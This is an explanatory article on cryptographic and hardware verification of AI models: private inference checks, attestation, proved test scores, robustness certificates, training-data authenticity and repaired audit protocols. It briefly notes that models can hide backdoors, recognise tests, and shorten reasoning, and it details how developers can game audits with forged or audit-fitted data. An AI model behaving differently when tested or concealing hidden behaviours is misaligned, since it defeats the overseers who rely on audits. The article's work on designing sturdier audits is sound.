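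Pal and colleagues start from private inference, in which the provider computes on a prompt it can't read. The customer hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and compares the model's scores at those places with a table computed in advance. In a stronger version, the customer also mixes one of 100 secret signals into the other tokens and checks that the signal comes through. This took 22 seconds for one token from Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier proof system.

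This approach requires more assumptions, though. The weights must be public, a trusted party must compute the table, and the two servers that share the computation must not collude. A cheater has up to a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the secret signal, which is very high by cryptographic standards. The customer also reads the signal correctly only about 99% of the time at each token, so if errors at different tokens were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time.

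### Hardware attestation

A different approach is to have the machine report what software it is running. Some processors can run programs in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how such a processor convinces an outsider:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the code and configuration loaded into it.
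2. It signs the hash, together with a fresh random number from the verifier, using a key that the chip maker has certified.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and looks for the hash on a list of approved software.

The hash can cover the weights, system prompt, sampling code and filters together, without anyone having to translate them into a circuit. The model also keeps its normal floating-point arithmetic. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% on an H100. Bicakci applies the idea to an agency that scores grant applications with a language model. For each application, the agency would keep a signed record of the model, scoring rules, prompt template, input and result. An appeal board could check this record without seeing the secret scoring rules.

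Song objects that attestation transfers trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to leaks. Physical attacks on such processors are a further risk. Attestation also works only on certain GPUs, which rules out Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. The validity of a cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the machine that made it, so a stolen chip key wouldn't help anyone forge one.

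The list of approved software needs just as much trust. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so someone has to examine each version before adding it to the list. If that person overlooks a back door, or leaves an old version with a known flaw on the list, the attestation will still pass. A provider that updates its prompt or filters every week would need a new approval each time.

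Attestation, like a proof's statement, covers only part of the system. In Bicakci's design, software outside the protected area cleans each application before the model reads it, for example by removing invisible text. The agency records hashes of the original and cleaned versions. An auditor can use these to tell that the text changed, but has to repeat the cleaning to find out whether it removed a legitimate paragraph. Bicakci states that a valid record doesn't mean the model scored the application fairly.

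A provider can use attestation for the whole service and proofs for a random sample of replies. Pal and colleagues similarly suggest combining attestation with their test tokens, which could expose a substituted model even if someone had forged the attestation.

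## Does a proof show that the weights are safe?

A proof can show that hidden weights pass a safety test if someone has written the test as a formula that a circuit can compute, such as "scores at least 95% on these questions." Nobody has worked out how to compute "will not cause serious harm." Whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the weights don't contain that information.

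*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for proving that AI systems comply with regulations. The paper suggests that the framework could verify the use of an approved model, a fair dataset or "any other arbitrary requirement", but also explains that an audit needs a baseline fixed in advance. Someone must therefore turn a requirement like fairness into a dataset, a formula and a threshold before a developer can prove anything, and the proof will be just as valid if those choices are poor.

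Suppose the toy model f(x) = 3x + 5 sets the dose of a drug, in milligrams, for a symptom score x from 0 to 10. A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so checking the scores 0 and 10 in a circuit is enough to prove that no dose exceeds 40 milligrams. The proof covers every input and keeps the 3 and the 5 secret. Whether 40 milligrams is safe is a medical question, and the answer may differ between an adult and a child.

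### From a correct computation to a safe model

Suppose a developer proves that a committed language model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with making weapons. Anyone who concludes that the model is safe is relying on four claims:

1. The computation was correct. The committed weights produced these replies, and the scoring rule counted 990 refusals.
2. The test measures the property. The requests resemble what a dangerous person would ask, and the scoring rule can tell a refusal from a reply that apologises and then helps.
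3. The property carries over to use. The model also refuses requests that weren't in the test, including those in other languages or late in a long conversation.
4. The property is enough for safety. The model does no serious harm in some other way, for example by helping with fraud.

Cryptography proves only the claim that the computation was correct. Suppose each of the other three claims has a 90% chance of being true if the claims before it are true. The conclusion then has a 73% chance of being true even with a perfect proof. If people were already 99% confident in the developer's reported score, the proof would raise the overall figure by less than one percentage point. If they were only 50% confident, the proof would double the figure from 36% to 73%. Proofs are therefore most useful between parties that distrust each other, but even there the conclusion is no more certain than the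 evidence for the other claims.

Test results can be poor evidence that weights are safe. Luck and colleagues built a model that scored over 99% on an audit set and under 30% on new samples of the same kind. Developers and attackers can also hide behaviours in weights so that testing does not find them. Current models often recognise tests, so how they behave during a test is a weaker guide to how they behave in use.

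A harmful reply can be computed correctly, so it is as easy to prove as a harmless one. Song accepts this limit for FlashProve-Next, which doesn't protect against a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning, because the shortened reasoning would still be computed from the committed weights and prompt.

### Proving a test score

In 2024, South and colleagues built a system to let outsiders verify the test results that developers report for private models. Using a toolkit called ezkl, the system converts a model from a standard file format into a circuit and makes one proof for each test example. The developer publishes these proofs together as an attestation, which establishes that weights with a particular hash gave the listed outputs on the public test inputs. Anyone can calculate the score from those outputs.

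They demonstrated the method on eight kinds of model, from a linear regression with about 30 parameters to nanoGPT, a small language model with 250,000. Proving one output took 0.1 seconds for the regression and 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) for nanoGPT. nanoGPT also needed a 219 GB proving key, the file of parameters the prover uses to make proofs, although checking a proof took under three seconds. The part of an image generator that produces the picture had about a million parameters but took 142 seconds, because proving time depends mainly on the number of operations, and nanoGPT performs more of them.

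This system needs a separate proof for each token of a language model's answer. Proving a 100-token answer from nanoGPT one token at a time would take about 77 hours, though several machines could share the work. FlashProve now takes about a minute to prove its full window on a model 1.6 million times larger, using a GPU instead of an ordinary processor.

South and colleagues write that they aim to remove the need to trust the model provider. If the proof system is sound, their method does this for the score. They don't claim that it does so for the model's quality, and they warn that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A provider could train a model to do well on the chosen tests and then serve exactly that model. Every proof would be valid even if the model were bad at everything else.

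Their design also involves a trade-off between secrecy and evidence. If the developer publishes the proofs for all the examples, other people can look for problems that the original test didn't cover. They might discover that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy works much better on white men than on other people. Published outputs could also help a competitor train a copy, so the developer may prefer a further proof that reveals only the overall score. That proof is just as sound, but it gives an auditor much less information.

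### Properties that hold for every input in a range

Some mathematical properties cover every input within a stated range, while a test covers only a list of examples. Proofs of these properties therefore come closer to proofs of safety than test results do.

*Certified but Private* describes PANDA, a system for proving local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of x₀. For an image, this means that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the label. Another of the paper's examples is a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms, where a typo shouldn't change the prediction.

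There are far too many nearby inputs to test one at a time, so PANDA uses an existing algorithm called CROWN, which puts straight lines above and below each curved or bent function in the network.

1. An input x between −1 and 1 enters a neuron that computes z = 2x + 1, so z lies between −1 and 3. The neuron outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers "cat" as long as this output is below 4.
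2. The line 0.75z + 0.75 equals the neuron's output at both ends of the range, where the values are 0 and 3. The output's graph bends upwards, so it can't rise above the line in between.
3. Substituting 2x + 1 for z turns the line into 1.5x + 1.5, which is at most 3 when x is at most 1. The model therefore answers "cat" for every x in the range.

A verifier who checks the two ends of the line learns something about infinitely many inputs. CROWN repeats the substitution backwards through every layer of a network. For smoother functions, PANDA needs checks at four points per line. The prover searches outside the circuit for good lines, and the proof only has to confirm that they are valid, which saves a lot of work.

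The largest networks tested had 2.9 million parameters and classified handwritten digits. Proofs took four to six minutes to make and 10 to 14 seconds to check. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 parameters. For simplicity, the researchers timed versions of the underlying protocols that are not zero-knowledge, and estimate that hiding the weights would increase proving time by a small constant factor.

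PANDA is an advance, but it is still far from practical for models as large as current language models. Its proving time grows with the cube of the number of neurons per layer. Widening the digit network until it had Maverick's 400 billion weights would multiply the time by about 50 million, from four minutes to more than 300 years on the single processor core used in the tests. Faster hardware would reduce the time, but the method would also have to be extended to the more complicated layers of a language model.

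Each proof also covers only one input and those close to it, so a proof about one image gives no guarantee about a very different one. CROWN can fail to certify an input even when the model is robust there. The proof applies to the rounded version of the network, and experiments, rather than a theorem, support its relevance to the original. Azkaban, a related system, accounts for rounding in its guarantee but takes longer to make proofs.

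A model can be locally robust everywhere and still give wrong answers, as a model that labels every image "7" does. In the hospital example, someone also has to show that a typo changes the input by less than ε, because the circuit measures change only as a distance between lists of numbers.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that keeps the customer's input secret as well as the weights. The model's owner and the customer compute the robustness bound together in 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the model and the connection. The security guarantee assumes that both follow the protocol, so it does not protect against an owner who cheats to get a better result.

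### Proving that a program meets a specification

Formal verification of ordinary software can cover every possible run of a program, including runs that never end. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this while keeping the program secret. In that paper, a "model" is a description of a system's possible states and the steps between them, not a trained neural network.

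In one example, a program tries to connect to another computer and must not wait forever. The prover assigns each state a whole number, such as the largest number of waiting steps that could still follow. The proof shows that this number never rises and that it falls with every waiting step. Since the number can't go below zero, the waiting must end.

Within two hours, the general version of the method could handle about 4,000 states, and a version for programs written as simple linear rules could handle about two million. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already has 10 billion possible two-token prompts, so checking its behaviour state by state is infeasible.

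Someone must also write the specification. "The program eventually stops waiting" has a precise logical form, but nobody has found one for "the model never helps anyone build a weapon". The method may be more useful for the software around a model. A company could specify, for example, that its payment program never sends money before a person has approved the transfer. This guarantee could be valuable even if the model requesting the payment is unreliable.

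### A certificate of generalisation

A developer can try to prove that a model generalises instead of specifying what it should do. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. Nobody can measure this exactly, because the new data doesn't exist yet. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving the value of a related quantity that a circuit can compute.

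Sharpness is the amount by which a model's loss on its training data rises when its weights change slightly. Models with low sharpness tend to generalise better. Directional sharpness measures how stable this quantity remains over several small changes:

1. A public random seed selects a few training examples.
2. The procedure estimates the sharpness on these examples.
3. It changes the weights slightly, using a training method that normally moves a model towards regions of low sharpness.
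4. It repeats these steps five or ten times and calculates how much the sharpness fluctuated, after adjusting for the size of the loss.

Measuring small groups of examples can reveal a problem that is missed when averaging over the full dataset. If one example pulls a weight up by 5 and another pulls it down by 5, the average pull is zero and the model looks stable, but measuring each example separately shows that both pulls are large.

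Across 1,152 image models, directional sharpness predicted the gap between training and test performance better than earlier measures did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 compared with 0.58 for the best of them. It also detected faults that test accuracy missed. In one comparison, two models had almost the same accuracy on clean images, but one had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates, and it scored about 16 times higher on directional sharpness. This is encouraging, but each comparison of this kind in the main experiments involved only one pair of models.

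Proving directional sharpness is also much faster than proving the whole training run. For VGG-11, the image network from Kaizen's tests, Tan and colleagues estimate that it would take 89 minutes instead of more than 13 years. They calculated both figures from Kaizen's published timings and did not run either proof.

The certificate shows that directional sharpness, computed on the committed weights and training data, is below a threshold. Tan and colleagues state that this doesn't prove the model generalises. Their theorem shows that a model in a stable region has bounded sharpness, but not that every model with low sharpness generalises well. The verifier has to choose the threshold by comparing models of known quality, and needs separate evidence that the training data is authentic.

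Tan and colleagues also explain why no such measure can detect every problem. If a backdoor responds only to inputs that never occur in normal data, the model could still generalise perfectly by the usual definition. Some hidden objectives may be statistically independent of the training data, and then no examination of the weights and that data alone could detect them. Good generalisation can also make a model more dangerous, since a model that has learned to write convincing scam messages may write them equally well for new victims.

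### Keeping the audited weights in place

An audit of a model's weights does not help customers if the provider later replaces those weights. South and colleagues describe a vendor that trains a model further to make it safer, which somewhat reduces its performance. The vendor reports the safer version's results but then serves the version without the extra training. A shared commitment prevents this switch for any reply that a customer checks.

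Proving which version of a model is running helps even when the audit is imperfect, because without that proof an excellent evaluation might apply to a model that nobody is using. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI of a meeting on AI verification, suggests that such proofs are feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

A commitment can expose a vendor that swaps models, but not a single model that behaves differently during tests. South and colleagues compare their vendor to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests until 2015, but the comparison fits only in part. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, the software in Volkswagen's cars recognised a laboratory test and changed the engine's performance. The cars had the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a commitment to it would have matched in both places.

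A fixed commitment also lets people improve an audit later. South and colleagues suggest that a civil liberties organisation could supply a new test set if people begin to suspect that a model treats one group unfairly. The developer would then have to prove the result on that test set for the weights already in service, and could not substitute a specially prepared model.

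## Does a proof show that the committed data is honest?

A proof of training takes the committed data as given, and so does any later audit of that data. The commitment stops the developer from changing the data unnoticed, but it doesn't show where the data came from, whether the data is true or complete, or whether the developer has a second, undisclosed data set.

In the toy model's single training step, the example "input 1, correct answer 8" moved the weights from 1 and 3 to 3 and 5. If the developer records the correct answer as 10, the error is 6 instead of 4, and the same step gives weights of 4 and 6. The developer can prove this run as easily as the honest one, because the procedure does give 4 and 6 on the committed example.

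Most researchers in the field assume the data is honest and prove the rest. Peng and colleagues call data authenticity underexplored and write that most work assumes the data sets are legitimate. Tan and colleagues place forged data sets outside their threat model and say that other work on proofs of training also assumes authentic data. ZkAudit has the same limit. This is a reasonable way to divide up a research problem, but a developer who wants to cheat will then do so by falsifying the data.

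### Four kinds of bad record

A developer training a model on a hospital's patient records could invent patients, record wrong diagnoses for real patients, enter the same patient several times, or leave some patients out. A proof can expose some of these faults if the statement being proved includes a suitable check.

| Fault | What a check on the committed data can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
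| Fabricated record | the record follows stated rules, such as an age between 0 and 120 | confirmation from someone who knows that the patient exists |
| Wrong label | the label agrees with the other entries in the record | the original test result or a second opinion |
| Duplicated record | no two records are identical | a link between each record and one real person |
| Omitted record | nothing about who is missing | an independent list of who should be there |

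Exact copies are the easiest fault to expose. The prover can sort the records inside the proof and show that no two adjacent records are equal. A developer can get around this check by altering each copy slightly, for example by changing a patient's weight by a gram. Omissions are the hardest fault to expose, because missing records leave no trace in the data that the proof covers.

A developer could also prove that its data passes a statistical test, for example that the average age is close to the average in a trusted sample. Luck and colleagues show that this is weak protection, because forged data can be made to pass. They start with forged training data and add many copies of the trusted sample, until the averages are as close as the test requires. The forged records still determine how the model behaves elsewhere. They prove that this method works against a broad family of tests, including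 Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, but they don't claim that it works against every possible test.

Another problem is that different data can produce the same weights. In the toy model, suppose the procedure averages over a batch of two examples, "input 0, answer 7" and "input 2, answer 9". The starting model answers 3 and 5, which is 4 too low each time. The average correction is 4 for each weight, so the step again produces the weights 3 and 5. Someone who trained on the original example could later commit to these two instead and truthfully prove that they produce the model's weights. Finding such a substitute for a large network, with exact arithmetic and a fixed order of examples, would probably be much harder. Even if no substitute can be found, the developer may have trained fifty other models on other data and used the results to decide which run to prove.

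### Ten copies of one patient

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Let D and D′ be data sets that differ in a single record, and let the training procedure add random noise. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set R of possible trained models,

P(Train(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D′) is in R),

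where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with Anna's record as without it. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anna is in the data can become at most 73% sure by studying the model.

The standard private training method limits how far each record can pull the weights in one step, then adds enough noise to hide a pull of that size. Confidential-DPproof lets a developer prove that it followed this method on committed data. Luck and colleagues show that the developer can weaken the privacy guarantee simply by copying the records of the people whose privacy it wants to erode. The method limits each copy separately, so if ten copies of Anna's record fall in the same step, together they can pull the weights ten times as far as the noise is meant to hide.

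The guarantee for ten copies follows from the definition:

1. Removing one copy changes one record, so the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε.
2. Removing a second copy allows another factor of e^ε, which makes e^2ε in total.
3. After all ten, the factor is at most e^10ε. The data with Anna and the data without her therefore satisfy the definition only with 10ε in place of ε.

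The guarantee has weakened from ε = 1 to ε = 10, which raises the limit on the ratio from about 2.7 to about 22,000. The person who started at 50% could now become 99.995% sure that Anna is in the data. These are upper limits, and a particular model may leak much less, but the certificate no longer rules out a leak that large.

In practice the method gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The same ten steps multiply δ by 1 + e + e² + … + e⁹, or about 12,800. An allowance of one in 100,000 becomes about 13%, which is far too large for a privacy guarantee.

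The training proof is valid, and it correctly establishes that the committed weights came from running the private training method on the committed records. The error comes when someone reads a guarantee about one record as a guarantee about one person. This can happen without cheating, for example when a hospital stores a new record for each visit, so that a patient with ten visits has ten records. Luck and colleagues point to the same failure in private database queries when several entries belong to one user.

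### Questions that only an outsider can answer

A developer might try to avoid these problems by having the proof rely on outside checks, such as a doctor's judgement of whether a diagnosis is right. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies when this is possible. In one of its examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check this without seeing the records, but a physician has to assess them. In another, a company wants to show a prospective partner that its secret drug molecule passes a toxicity test. The partner can't run the test without a sample of the molecule, which would reveal its structure.

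The paper treats the physician or the laboratory as an oracle, a source that anyone can query but whose answers no formula can compute. The prover has confidential data w and wants to show that a public procedure accepts w after querying the oracle. An ordinary proof can't cover this because the procedure would have to be written as a circuit of sums and products, and examining a patient can't be written that way.

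Chiesa and colleagues prove that some procedures of this kind have no zero-knowledge protocol, even if the verifier can run for as long as the whole procedure takes, or considerably longer. The result also holds for a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't recover all of it or find another secret that would pass.

The argument uses a table of random zeros and ones, with 100 columns and 2¹⁰⁰ labeled rows. The oracle reveals one entry at a time to anyone who gives the row's label and a column number. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is that row's label. Anyone who knows the label can check the claim by asking the oracle for the row's 100 entries. Finding such a row without the label is infeasible, because each row has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being all zeros. The claim is false for the roughly 37% of such tables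 that have no all-zero row.

1. Take a table with no all-zero row. A cheater picks any row and runs the honest prover's program, but whenever the program asks the oracle about that row, the cheater supplies zeros instead of the real answers.
2. The program then sends the verifier exactly the messages it would send if the row really were all zeros.
3. The verifier puts its own questions to the real oracle. It has to reject here, but it would have to accept if the row really were all zeros.
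4. The two cases differ only in that row, so the verifier has to ask about it to tell them apart. To do that it needs the label.

A protocol that reliably catches this cheater therefore also reveals an honest prover's secret to the verifier. In the drug example, each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed. The partner can't ask the laboratory about a molecule without naming it.

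The theorem shows that no method works for every procedure, but methods do exist for many procedures. If the physician's answers depend only on a blood pressure reading, the employer can ask about every possible reading in advance and publish the answers in a table. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof can then use the table without revealing the employee's reading. The theorem also assumes that the oracle's answers are independent random bits, whereas real molecules with similar structures often give similar test results. Someone may find a private protocol for a particular laboratory test, but it would have to use a special feature of that test.

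Adding a second AI system doesn't remove the obstacle. In a debate, one system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a judge decides. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only the defender knows it, the judge and the attacker together are in the same position as the single verifier, so the same argument applies. Chiesa and colleagues prove this for debates in which the honest attacker runs in a reasonable time.

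### Signed answers

The obstacle disappears if the oracle signs its answers. The physician or laboratory has a secret signing key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check signatures. For each question q, it returns the answer a with a signature on the pair (q, a). The verifier can then confirm that an answer is genuine without asking the oracle the question.

In the employee's case, the protocol would work like this:

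1. The AI system puts its questions about the medical records to the physician, who signs each question together with the answer.
2. The system checks that the public procedure, given these answers, accepts the conclusion "fit to work at heights".
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it has medical records, questions, answers and valid signatures that lead the procedure to accept. The employer sees the conclusion, the physician's public key and the proof.

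Sending the employer the signed questions and answers would be just as convincing, but it would reveal the medical details in the questions, which the proof hides. To prove a false conclusion, the system would have to forge a signature on a wrong answer. Chiesa and colleagues show that this construction works for every procedure that consults an oracle, and that the verifier's check is short. The construction relies only on the standard assumption that nobody can feasibly find hash collisions.

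The employer now has to trust the physician. In the paper's definition, the signer sees every question, including the private data in it, and must keep the questions secret, sign only correct answers, and protect its key. If the physician signs a wrong answer, by mistake or for money, the system can make a valid proof of the wrong conclusion.

Real sources, unlike the oracle in the theorem, can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a toxicity test wrongly passes a harmful molecule 5% of the time. A company that runs the test 20 times on such a molecule has a 64% chance of getting at least one signed pass, and it can leave the failures out of the proof. The paper's signer prevents this by returning the old answer whenever someone repeats a question. Two laboratories would have to share their records to do the same. The laboratory must also check that the sample is the molecule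 named in the question, because the signature covers only what the laboratory wrote down.

### Who signs the training data?

The same idea works for training data. A signed source is an outside party, person or device that signs the data it supplies. If all the data comes from signed sources, the developer can prove that every record in the committed data set has a valid signature. The developer then can't invent records on its own, but the verifier has to trust the signers instead, so how much this helps depends on who they are.

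Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in the data could sign their own record. The developer would then prove that each record carries a signature from a different person, which would rule out the ten copies of Anna's record even if the copies differed slightly. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would withstand other kinds of forged data. Someone would also have to maintain a list of real people's keys, or the developer could create 10,000 keys and sign 10,000 invented records itself. Patients can confirm their age and address, but most can't confirm a diagnosis, so a genuine signature doesn't show that the label is correct.

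An instrument such as a blood analyser or a camera can sign its measurements as it makes them. This protects against later changes and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. If the instrument also numbers its measurements, a gap in the numbers shows that the developer left something out. But the signature doesn't show whose blood was in the analyser, or whether the camera was pointing at a street or at a photograph of one. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer to protect the key and the staff to use the instrument properly.

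Registries and other authorities can sign whole data sets, which takes much less organisation than collecting signatures from every patient. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system of this kind for language models. In the paper's example, a medical professional asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients, and the answer should come from a model trained on that hospital's records. The system matches the question to an approved data set with signed metadata, then proves that the reply came from a model bound to that data set. If no approved data set is relevant enough, the system gives no answer. Generating each proof takes less than a second.

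That speed is possible because the system doesn't prove the training steps. Namazi and colleagues call the result a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This doesn't rule out exposure to other data. Their experiment fine-tuned an existing model, and a hospital's signature doesn't cover the data used to train that model earlier. The signed hospital records may also contain errors and duplicates.

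### Dates and inspections

A developer can also commit to its training data early and have the commitment dated in a public register. Suppose a newspaper complains in June that a model learned from its articles. A developer with no earlier commitment could then assemble a data set without those articles and claim to have used it. A commitment from January rules this out, provided that whoever runs the register can't backdate entries.

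A developer who planned to cheat could have committed to two data sets in January, one with the articles and one without, so an early date doesn't show that the data is honest. The register should therefore allow only one data set per model, and each entry should name the model's commitment. A proof of training would then show whether training on the registered data produces the model's weights. Such a proof still takes far too much computation for large language models, so for them the entry shows only that the data set existed in January and that the developer said it belonged to this model.

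An outside auditor can catch errors that signatures miss. After the developer commits to the data, the auditor picks records at random, and the developer reveals them with evidence that they belong to the committed set. The auditor then compares them with the hospital's files or calls the patients. As with random checks of replies, checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record if 1% are bad. This works only if the auditor can recognise a bad record and the patients accept that a stranger will read their records.

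Random inspection is unlikely to find a few duplicates. If ten of 100,000 records are copies of Anna's, a sample of 300 has only about a 0.04% chance of including two of them. Random inspection can't find omissions, because the auditor draws only from the records that the developer included. To look for omissions, the auditor can draw 300 names from the hospital's own patient list and ask the developer to prove that each is in the committed data. This check can't detect the omission of patients who aren't on the hospital's list.

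These methods work better together. A hospital could sign one record per patient and publish the total number, the developer could prove that it used all of them, and an auditor could compare a sample with the paper files. The developer could then get false data past these checks only if the hospital helped and the auditor missed the false records or agreed to ignore them, which is much harder than editing a file alone. But if the hospital also owns the company that sells the model, its signature is hardly better evidence than the developer's own word.

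## Does a proved test score hold on new data?

A proof of a test score covers only the fixed set of examples used in the audit. The score is good evidence about new data only if the developer committed to the model before learning which examples the auditor would use. A developer who knew the examples in advance can pass the audit with a model that is wrong most of the time on other data.

Even for the toy model, it matters whether the developer commits to the weights before or after seeing the test. Suppose the right answer to every input x from 0 to 100 is 3x + 5, modulo 101, and an auditor announces a test with a single question, the input 2. The developer can then commit to the weights 0 and 11, which make the model answer 11 to everything. That is right for the input 2 and wrong for the other 100 inputs, yet the developer can validly prove a perfect score. If the auditor instead waits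 for the commitment and then picks an input at random, the same model has only a 1 in 101 chance of passing.

### Passing a test that the developer has seen

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luck and colleagues measured how large this gap can become. In their main example, an insurance company saves money by refusing claims, but an auditor requires its model to be at least 95% accurate. The company succeeds if its model reaches 95% accuracy on the known audit set, falls below 95% on claims in general, and refuses more than 90% of them.

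The experiments used six public data sets on subjects such as income, credit and crime. For each, the researchers set aside 30% of the data as new examples and gave the dishonest developer an audit set of 1,000 examples (500 for one small data set). The models were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple comparisons. One of these trees was the model that scored over 99% on its audit set and under 30% on new examples, where random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%.

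Fairness audits failed just as badly on the three data sets used to test them. The fairness gap between men and women was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on new data. A gap of 1 means everyone in one group gets a favourable decision and nobody in the other group does.

A proof of training doesn't prevent these attacks, because the developer follows the training procedure correctly on data it has chosen to score well on the audit. Keeping most of the audit set secret isn't enough either, because the attacks still worked when the developer knew only a small fraction of it.

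Statistical tests on the training data did not expose the attack. Luck and colleagues tried Welch's t-test and Levene's test, which compares how widely values are spread. At the usual 5% significance level, such tests flag about one honest data set in twenty by chance, but they flagged none of the forged ones, which matched the audit set more closely than honest data did.

The attack was weaker on neural networks. On employment data, the networks averaged about 89% on the audit set and 70% on new examples. The audit score is still misleading, but such a model would fail an audit that required 95%. Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary, and they did not test large language models.

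### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published schemes for auditing hidden models and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. Two fairness schemes, Confidential-PROFITT and P2NIA, let the developer supply the audit data. Confidential-DPproof, the scheme for private training, fails because a developer can copy records. The other three, which include ezDPS, don't specify when the developer sees the audit set, but their designers suggest using public data sets, which a developer can study before committing.

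Three schemes resist the attack. In a 2022 system by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model before the customer reveals the test set. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case, so there is no audit set to learn. OATH checks fairness on the queries real customers send. The guarantees from all three still cover only the examples they check, not the wider population.

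Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier cryptography is not broken. The proofs correctly establish a score on the stated audit set, but it is a mistake to assume that the score applies to other data. Changing only the order of the steps fixes several of the schemes, and the proof system stays the same.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

The repaired audit has three steps:

1. The developer commits to the model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
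2. The auditor draws n fresh examples at random from the population of interest and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model's error rate on these examples is below an agreed limit.

The developer can't change the weights after seeing the examples, because the commitment is binding. The examples are therefore independent of the model, and the auditor can use ordinary statistics to estimate how the model performs on the whole population.

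Let t be the error rate that the auditor considers acceptable, and let δ be a margin for bad luck in the draw. The auditor accepts if the error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, the probability that the sample's error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.0007. If t is 5%, the developer passes with up to 700 mistakes, or 7%. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less has at most a 0.0007 chance of failing, and one with a true error rate above 9% has at most a 0.0007 chance of passing. Models between 5% and 9% may pass or fail. Someone who relies on the certificate should therefore assume an error rate of up to 9%, which is t + 2δ.

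Halving the margin to 0.01 takes four times as many examples, because the formula squares δ. The bound overstates the chance of a misleading score when errors are uncommon. A model that is wrong 9% of the time would make 700 or fewer mistakes in 10,000 examples less than once in 200 billion audits, so an auditor could use fewer examples with a more exact formula.

Testing fairness requires a larger sample, because the auditor has to estimate a rate for each of two groups. The bound becomes 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of examples from the smaller group, and the certificate guarantees only that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, the auditor needs about 100,000 random examples to get 10,000 from that group. With δ = 0.02, the true gap could be eight percentage points above t.

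### Choosing the population

The guarantee applies only to the population the auditor sampled, and only while that population stays the same. An insurer's claims change after a flood, or when the company starts selling to younger drivers. Tan and colleagues point out that test sets can miss such changes and can also contain errors. The problem is worse for a chatbot because nobody has a list of next year's requests to sample. An auditor could sample last month's requests, but people ask for different things once a model gains new abilities.

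An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If a model is wrong half the time for a group that makes up 4% of customers, those mistakes add only two percentage points to the overall error rate. The auditor would have to sample that group separately to measure its error rate.

Auditors can avoid guessing about future use by checking real queries as they arrive, as *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes with a system called OATH. The number of queries that the auditor must check stays roughly constant as the service grows, and checking each one takes under ten seconds on average, even for networks with tens of millions of parameters. But the evidence arrives only after the model has made decisions about people. The method also suits fairness better than accuracy, because an auditor can count approvals immediately but may need months to learn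 whether an insurance claim was genuine. Luck and colleagues add that OATH assumes that the provider, the customers and the auditor don't collude, so a provider that invented customers could distort the result.

### Reused examples and repeated attempts

The second step of the repaired audit reveals the examples to the developer, who can then study them before committing to the next version. Each set of examples can therefore be used for only one audit. A developer that releases ten updates a year would need 100,000 new examples a year at the sample size above, which is expensive if experts have to write the questions and answers.

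One alternative is secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. The auditor could keep the examples hidden during the audit and reuse them. But the scores still reveal some information about the examples, so a developer who submits many versions and keeps each change that raises the score gradually fits the model to the hidden examples.

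*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a simple form of this effect, in which a researcher repeats an experiment with different random seeds and reports the best result. The study scored models by AUC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Choosing the best of 10 seeds raised the score by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The gain shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the data set, so larger audit sets give some protection.

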